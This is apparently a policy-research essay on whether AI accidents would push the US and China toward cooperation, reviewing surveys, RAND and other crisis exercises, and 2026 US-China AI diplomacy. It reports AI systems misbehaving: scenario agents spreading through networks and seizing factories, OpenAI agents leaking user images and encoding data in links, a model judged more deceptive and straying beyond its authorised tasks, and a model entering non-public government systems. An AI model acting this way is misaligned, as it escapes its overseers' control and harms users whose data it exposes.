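In all these games the loss came from chance and a general failure to pay. COVID-19 showed that people behave very differently when they think one country is responsible. A survey experiment would be a good way to study this. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same account of an AI-caused blackout, changing only whether the system was American, Chinese or of unknown origin, and then ask everyone about a treaty with China. Any difference between the groups would be the effect of blame.

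A survey that measured only support for a treaty after an AI accident would miss any rise in support for military AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and gave different groups different texts about an AI arms race with China, none of which described an accident. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. The two answers were almost uncorrelated, so people who supported one policy were not noticeably less likely to support the other. A public frightened by an accident might want more of both, much as the governments that signed the 1963 test ban went on building missiles.

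The research on near-misses also implies that the wording of such a story matters a lot. "Engineers restored power within two days" and "hospitals came within hours of running out of fuel" could describe the same blackout and produce different answers. People who only read about a blackout, like the sceptics in the forecasting study, may also respond differently from people who lived through one.

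Public opinion alone would not tell us what governments would do, because leaders do the negotiating. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, had players elect representatives to play a collective-risk game for them and let them re-elect or replace those representatives after each game. The voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer representatives to make up nearly all of the shortfall. That can work in a group with enough fair members, but if both publics in a two-state race chose selfish leaders, nobody would make up the shortfall.

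## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

A president facing an AI disaster would turn to advisers, most of whom would never have thought about such an event. In a tabletop exercise, current or former officials and other experts are given an invented crisis and say what they would advise. Some recent exercises began with an AI accident and others with a rival's breakthrough, so comparing them may show whether a shared threat makes advisers more willing to recommend cooperation than a rival's lead does.

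### How a tabletop exercise works

RAND has run the largest series of crisis exercises. Its "Day After" method grew out of studies of nuclear proliferation, and RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an early exercise that applied it to cyberattacks. Between January and June 1995, researchers ran a scenario about an Iranian threat to Saudi Arabia six times, revising it as they went.

RAND's current series of exercises is about AGI. Girven, who works on it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

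A run takes two hours, and the ten to sixteen players need no preparation. In most runs they play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options drawn up by their fictional staffs and recommend a course to the president. The scenario then moves forward, usually with the crisis getting worse, and the players repeat the process.

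Crisis exercises can show what experienced people try first and what they find they lack. In one scenario, players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but realised they did not know which infrastructure that was.

A crisis exercise can't show how often real governments would make the same choices as its players. If only half of all possible groups would recommend talking to Beijing, four groups in a row would still all recommend it one time in sixteen, and some of these reports have only four runs. RAND also chose players for their experience and interest in AI or national security, so they are not a random sample of the people who might be in office. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

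RAND's designers also write China's moves in advance, so an exercise can show whether American advisers would want to cooperate with China, but not whether China would agree.

### An attack without a culprit

Robot Insurgency is the most useful scenario for judging the effect of an accident, because the players learn halfway through that they may have suspected the wrong culprit. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, describe four runs of it that began in spring 2025.

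In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through the world's networks and begun taking control of factories, and their goals are unknown.

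All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about who had done it, because their advice depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
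| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Rapid cooperation |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking China for close help with its computer networks.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is dangerous. Suppose mobilising against an innocent China would do the United States 10 units of harm, because it would lose China's help against the agents, and cooperating with a guilty China would do 30. Mobilising then looks better whenever the probability of Chinese guilt is above 25 per cent. A president who thought a rogue AI three times as likely as a Chinese attack would be at that threshold, and slightly more suspicion of China would lead them to mobilise.

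The players suggested steps that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could give investigators time to work. But the players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

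The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran other wargames, described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). The less sure players were that a government was behind an attack, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a president in the first days of a real blackout would probably find it hard to retaliate without knowing whom to hit, but also hard to wait without knowing what would come next.

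Once the players in Robot Insurgency learned that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis, so that both governments would already understand this kind of threat and could coordinate a response. American officials have since announced plans for an incident line, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A hotline that ran over those networks might therefore fail in such a crisis.

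This is the exercises' best support for the hopeful view. The same people had been discussing a possible war with China, and after receiving new information about the cause, they treated it as a necessary partner. But the danger also became much worse and more obviously global between the turns, so either the new information or the greater danger could have made cooperation more attractive.

The designers also gave the players a confirmed answer within a week, which real officials may not get. Investigators still have not established the origin of COVID-19, for example. Even with the confirmed answer, the players wanted better ways to find out who had made or owned such agents and whether an attack was accidental or deliberate. If the agents had come from a Chinese company, some players might have gone back to blaming China.

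The cooperation players wanted was also limited. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that players thought the government should have ready. None would limit the development of more powerful AI, and one plan would help keep research going during a crisis. In every run, at least some players wanted this, arguing that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. Players wanted Beijing's help but did not trust it, and they asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting American weakness during the emergency.

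Players in the middle of an emergency may leave treaties for later. However, in two runs they also discussed what the government could have done beforehand, and the idea they examined was fitting shutdown switches to robots and other connected products. The switches might well save lives, but the lesson is narrow because companies could install them and keep building stronger agents.

### An accident that others want to copy

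In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants, making this a much larger test than Robot Insurgency.

The players disagreed about whether to respond to the pandemic by restricting AI models or by focusing on the particular people and states that might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress, and debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of biological weapons and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

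A country can do most of these things without its rival's agreement, and some are aimed at the rival. The choice between restricting models and pursuing dangerous actors matters a great deal for an agreement with China. Limits on models would bind American companies as well as Chinese ones, while action against dangerous actors would let each government keep believing the danger came from somebody else.

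The scenario cannot show how much of this was a reaction to the accident, because it also included a weapons race. Players who hear that other states are trying to acquire a deadly virus will naturally ask for better intelligence. A version in which the virus escaped but nobody tried to copy it would be a useful comparison.

European officials faced a different problem, because the danger came from a company their own government had backed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional state-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against its developer meant admitting a governance failure and damaging a national asset. The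 officials also had no reliable way to judge the model's risks except by asking the developer.

In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government had some influence over FlowGPT but none over the new model. Restricting FlowGPT alone would now achieve much less, because criminals could switch to its competitor.

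Some officials wanted to use the crisis to make lasting changes, since it had brought attention, money and political will. Most of the ideas from the sessions were about better preparation, such as agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis and independent experts to test AI models. The officials also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They saw a need for international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, which is a good reason to negotiate beforehand.

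A crisis can also make officials want to give AI more freedom. The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a cyber-defence exercise with technology executives, was set in a dire 2027 scenario. According to Breaking Defense, the Army then considered giving its AI agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. Brandon Pugh, an Army cyber adviser, suggested that under a wave of attacks "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". More autonomy is sensible if human defenders are too slow to stop an AI attacker, but loosening control of AI systems could make matters worse if another system had caused the crisis by escaping control.

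### When the rival is ahead

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no accident. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

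The players often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, but they disagreed about the larger strategy, which suggests that a rival's programme does not always provoke a race. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's.

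Players who emphasised safety risks responded to the same Chinese moonshot by leaning towards an entente with Beijing, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantage.

The contrast between a shared threat and a rival's lead is not clear-cut. Some players facing a Chinese programme wanted a deal, and some facing rogue agents wanted to press on with AI research. Players' existing beliefs about AI mattered in both cases. Two of those beliefs concerned the size of the first-mover advantage and the danger of the technology, which also determine the game in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues.

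An accident could change the second belief and so move some advisers from the aggressive group to the cautious one. It would do less to sway someone who thought the first country to build AGI would rule the rest, and who might conclude that the more responsible country had to win. Nobody can measure this shift from the published scenarios, because Two Moonshots has a race without an accident and Viral Uplift has both from the start. RAND could measure it by telling half of its Two Moonshots groups about an accident and comparing their advice with the other half's.

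Players in Two Moonshots also wanted the government to have a quick way to check whether a claim to have built AGI was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. These questions would also matter after an accident. An accident at a Chinese laboratory might mean that China's programme was in trouble, or that it was further ahead than anyone had realised.

### What happened when rivals could answer back

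In Intelligence Rising, a game that began in 2018, participants play the rivals. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session with four teams representing technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. The teams compete to develop radically transformative AI, and each has to respond to what the others do.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and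 deception was common.

These results are some evidence that players do not easily cooperate even when they understand the danger. The game is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so the players heard a good deal about them. Their agreements were fragile because each side doubted that the other would keep its word, as expected in an assurance game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Such a change could make rivals more or less cooperative, but none of the twelve recurring storylines they list involves an accident that reconciled the rivals. The closest concerns a different kind of accident, disruptions to the supply of computer chips, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

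The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between actors who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also came to think that a successful agreement had to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. An accident would do little to meet this demanding condition. Two governments could both be terrified of losing control of AI and still refuse to stop, because each feared that the other would use a hidden lead to dominate it.

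The evidence consists only of patterns that three lead facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer, and some of them had helped design the game. The rules cast the players as competitors in a race to transformative AI, so they unsurprisingly raced. The games also ended two years before Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI risks. Still, the facilitators grew considerably more worried about a race, and above all about a war over AI, as they watched people play.

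### Who plays China

Almost all the players in these exercises were American or came from allied countries. Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places across Robot Insurgency's four runs, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a spring 2025 exercise by a Canadian think tank and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister.

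Even when a game has a Chinese team, its players may be Westerners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American citizens struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Playing Xi Jinping would presumably be harder still. The facilitators also found that, in the games, China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk. That may be true of the real China, or it may only reflect how the players imagined a government that does not have to win elections.

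Other exercises make China the attacker from the start. In July 2026, members of Congress took part in a CSIS exercise in which China attacked American networks, and some of the attacks used AI, according to Defense One (2026). CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which the American side had to divide its defences between traditional targets, such as ports and railways, and newer ones, such as AI systems that plan logistics. The Chinese side concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days.

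It is reasonable to prepare for an AI crisis caused by China, but a lawmaker whose only rehearsal had China as the culprit is likely to suspect China first when a real crisis begins. Sponsors choose scenarios based on what they fear. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the think tank CNAS, recommended that officials rehearse the decision to step in against a Chinese AGI programme, including when and how to do it. It also recommended diplomatic channels on AI with China, but none of its nine recommendations was to rehearse an accident with Chinese officials.

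Chinese experts took part in at least one role-play about an AI accident, during unofficial talks with Americans (DefenseScoop, 2024). In the scenario, one fictional country's weapon hit another's plane and killed the pilot. The exercise was partly meant to establish that an algorithm had gone wrong and nobody had intended the death. The participants quickly saw that this explanation would fail. When relations are as tense as those between the United States and China, an official said, "nobody's going to believe either side". People would normally assume the attack was deliberate unless both militaries had already done immense work on safety standards and transparency.

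This is only one small exercise, and a weapon that kills a pilot looks much more like an attack than a failing power grid does. But it tested what happens when each side has to take the other's word that rogue agents were responsible. In Robot Insurgency, RAND's players believed this because their own intelligence agencies told them so.

Experts from the two countries have kept talking unofficially. According to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a university in Beijing, they have discussed loss of control over AI, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, and many on both sides share similar concerns. Such talks would be a good place for a harder exercise. An American team and a Chinese team could sit in separate rooms, each with its own incomplete intelligence about the same blackout. The organisers could change only the evidence about who had built the AI system involved, and see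 whether either team believed the other when it said that the blackout was an accident.

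## AI incidents and US-China diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Several AI incidents caused minor alarm among governments in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year and planned a fourth meeting for December. The table lists these events by date, because an incident can't have caused a decision that officials had already made.

| 2026 | Alarms about AI | Talks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
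| April | Anthropic withholds its model Claude Mythos from the public | – | – |
| May | – | Beijing summit promises an AI dialogue | – |
| July | Cyberattack on Minnesota water utilities, possibly involving AI | Officials plan AI talks for September | China has AI partnerships with 28 countries |
| September | News of leaks by OpenAI's runaway agents | First AI talks under Trump, then the Washington summit | United States accuses six Chinese companies of copying its models |
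| October | – | No date for the next talks | China drafts export controls on AI |
| November | A week of technology outages | Shenzhen summit | United States tightens its chip controls |

### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to a limited group of organisations so they could fix their software before others had an equally capable model. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model.

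This was a capability demonstration, not an accident, because Mythos had not attacked anybody. About five weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed at a meeting in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July Trump published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to automate most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. The two governments held no official dialogue on AI for another ten months.

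But Mythos did not cause the Beijing summit, because Trump had accepted Xi's invitation the previous autumn. American and Chinese officials had also already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At most, Mythos moved AI up an existing agenda and made the old idea of an AI dialogue attractive to a president who had ignored it. That seems quite likely, since the official who had warned the banks became the main American negotiator on AI.

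Experts assessed the summit differently. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina forum of specialists, found the promise of the new channels uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* called the trade boards that the leaders also set up "a management device" that did not cover AI, advanced chips or export controls.

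Neither the United States nor China hurried to hold the talks promised in May, which took place in September. If the two governments had been frightened, they would probably have met sooner, as governments did after Chernobyl.

In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted talks out of fear of losing its lead rather than fear of AI, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. A rival that takes a request for restraint as a sign of weakness may conclude that it is winning and should keep going.

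### What the Washington summit agreed

Shortly before Xi's visit in September, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing AI "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On 20 September, in New York, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out chip export controls, the AI issue on which the two governments disagreed most.

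Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The ministry discussed it alongside tariff cuts and an extension of their trade truce.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House published its account of what they had agreed in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

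| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

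The Chinese ministry listed the AI agreement seventh of eight items. It also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum could matter as much as the AI agreement if an AI accident looked like an attack.

Neither text requires any action when an incident happens. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should follow a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also left its threshold undefined, but it did require governments to notify each other.

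An incident in Australia shows why the threshold for reporting matters. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government service that publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing about an apparently harmless intrusion. Beijing might have learned of it from its own investigators and assumed that American spies were responsible.

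Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in early October that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. Its article, which appeared on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), called on the two governments to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government failed to report. It said the September talks had been too short to cover these details, so officials had left them for November.

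Trump and Xi described the aim of the talks differently. The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump's remark is good evidence that the alarms of 2026 had not changed American payoffs, because the summit would have been an excellent opportunity to propose mutual restraint if he had begun to prefer it.

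*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the summit's value in its working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms. These could outlast the friendship between the two leaders. Two months later, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a kind of trust that ends when either of them leaves office.

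### OpenAI's runaway agents

On the last day of the summit, Fortune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The agents had also reportedly created nearly a million links containing encoded information. Because they did things nobody had asked them to do, the incident was much closer than Mythos to the accident that safety researchers fear, though the reported harm was small.

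Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The leak may have made OpenAI stricter, but the failed tests were reason enough to hold the model back. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

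Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The bill is hard to attribute to the agents because other events that month had also drawn attention to AI risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the subject had surged.

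In China, an early October article by Yuyuan Tantian treated runaway and escaping models as a problem for both countries and said both needed to know about such events at once. It did not demand that the United States stop. That is encouraging, because Chinese commentators could easily have presented the incident as proof of American recklessness.

The order of events limits how much the leak can explain. The leaders had promised a dialogue in May, officials had planned the September talks by July, and Bessent had proposed the alert system five days before Fortune's report. Officials may have known about the agents before the public did, so the incident could still have influenced the proposal, but the talks would have happened without it.

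### Whether the November dialogue met

On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, Wallstreetcn reported.

Bessent described the American plans in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he says the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A companion article, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

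Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi called for safety coordination. The main result on AI came the next day, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

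This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also requires little of either government, because neither military is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own, the word "major" leaves room for smaller operations, and neither side can inspect the other's command centres. Like the 1963 hotline, it could make a crisis less dangerous without slowing the competition.

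It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. An online discussion on 23 November covered Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), and the next day the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. The leaders' hour of talks in Shenzhen produced the statement on military decisions but no published rules for the incident channel. If those talks do not count as the exchange the leaders had promised, the dialogue seems to have missed its first deadline.

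### Competition in the same months

Disputes over AI continued during the talks. On 7 September the Chinese government said that the two sides were in contact about AI, China.com.cn reported. The next day, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. People familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

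Distillation isn't itself illegal, though American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In principle it could weaken the race, because being first is worth less if a rival can quickly copy the winner's models. The US government responded by trying to stop the copying, which would make a lead valuable again.

On 16 October, three weeks after the summit, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft, which would cover some models, agents and computing clusters but exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The same rule can keep dangerous models from criminals and valuable ones from competitors, so the draft alone doesn't show which aim mattered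 more to Beijing.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers could rent in data centres abroad. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia amid reports about a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion Huang disputes. He returned to the job on 23 November. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the chip rules among the things that could strain the détente.

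Bessent, the official responsible for the AI talks, saw no contradiction between them and the chip rules. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. This argument is an example of the saviour premium. According to AsiaOne, he also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which would leave the United States little reason to trade away its advantage.

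### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected that AI had caused the failures. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures.

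AI may still have played an indirect part. New models find security flaws much faster than people did, so organisations are rushing to fix those flaws, and a hurried fix can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the National Security Agency's outage. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage.

Under this explanation, no AI system misbehaved and nobody misused one. The incident channel might not cover such a case, since Bessent had described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's own models. The case would also be an ambiguous warning shot, because a government that blamed the outages on AI might either slow down the model that found the flaws or want that model to write better repairs.

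The United States did not accuse China of causing the failures, even though they affected an intelligence agency and the country's air traffic in the same week as new chip restrictions. A similar coincidence made RAND's players argue about war. Trump still flew to Shenzhen as planned, and Xi welcomed him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

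This case shows that officials do not always blame a rival when the cause is uncertain, but it was an easy case. Officials had ordinary technical explanations within days, and Trump wanted his trip to succeed. The United States and China were also negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. A president would have had less reason to be patient if a trade deal had just fallen through.

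### Voters, companies and the Chinese Communist Party

The American public was already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

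Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey suggests that people with these worries might want a deal with China, a stronger American AI programme or both. The 2026 polls therefore show that politicians could persuade voters to accept an agreement, but not that voters were demanding one.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. AI was a newly prominent issue, but candidates talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which requires an agreement with Beijing. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would have to sign any such bill, and laws that bind only American companies could make his officials more anxious about China's progress.

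Some companies slowed down on their own. On 30 November Dario Amodei wrote in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is not an example of an accident leading to restraint.

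The delay was also very small compared with the race. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of waiting. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors had made no commitments. The models predict roughly this result when one racer pauses alone.

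China's public language also changed. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself, might threaten humanity's survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

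An American official who thinks Beijing doesn't take loss of control seriously has good reason to expect it to race. The essay is better evidence against that belief than a speech to foreigners, because it was addressed to the Party's own officials. The essay itself doesn't restrict AI development, though. China drafted its export controls a few weeks earlier, and its economic planners promised faster AI legislation the same month, but neither measure would stop a Chinese company from training a more powerful model.

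### Fear, trade or rivalry

The events of 2026 loosely fit the view that fear produced the talks. An administration that had mocked safety concerns began to discuss AI risks after Mythos, and the incident channel would have little purpose unless someone expected incidents. But officials had arranged the summits for other reasons, and neither side gave up anything it valued.

The talks also served trade diplomacy. Treasury and commerce officials ran them and kept the awkward subject of chips off the agenda. The Chinese government praised the dialogue for its benefits as well as its safety, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). But a wish for good relations does not explain why the two governments chose to discuss AI incidents in particular. Fear and trade interests could have combined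 in the way Kelman found after other disasters, with fear speeding up diplomacy that trade had already started.

Talks and racing also grew together, possibly from the same cause. As AI becomes more powerful, governments have more reason to fear an accident and more reason to want the best system. A model like Mythos can strengthen both motives at once, so one would expect hotlines and chip controls in the same month even if neither influenced the other. This explanation seems to fit the year as a whole best. Fear may still have played a smaller part, and it probably affected what the governments talked about more than whether they talked.

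Who was to blame also seems to have mattered. Mythos and the runaway agents came from American companies, so Washington had no one in China to accuse, and talks went ahead. When American officials could blame Chinese actors, as with distillation and hackers' use of Chinese models, they made accusations and argued for staying ahead of China. COVID-19 would suggest the same pattern, but a handful of events in one year is not enough to establish it.

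### How far the evidence reaches

None of these events was a major accident. Mythos was a demonstration, the agents leaked a few dozen images, and the outages may have had little to do with AI. Like other near-misses, they may have reassured some people. From 2026 we can therefore learn only how governments respond when AI worries them slightly, which is by talking and agreeing to measures that require little of them.

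A blackout that killed thousands of people could have a different kind of effect. Leaders would face public anger within hours and could not put off the subject until the next trade round. That pressure might make restraint that requires sacrifice possible for the first time, or it might force leaders to name a culprit before investigators had identified one. Neither government faced that kind of pressure in 2026.

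The evidence also comes from one pair of leaders in an unusually friendly year, 2026, when both were trying to protect a trade truce. Trump and Xi are due to discuss the truce's future in Miami in mid-December. If they let it lapse, they may have much less to lose from a quarrel over the next accident.
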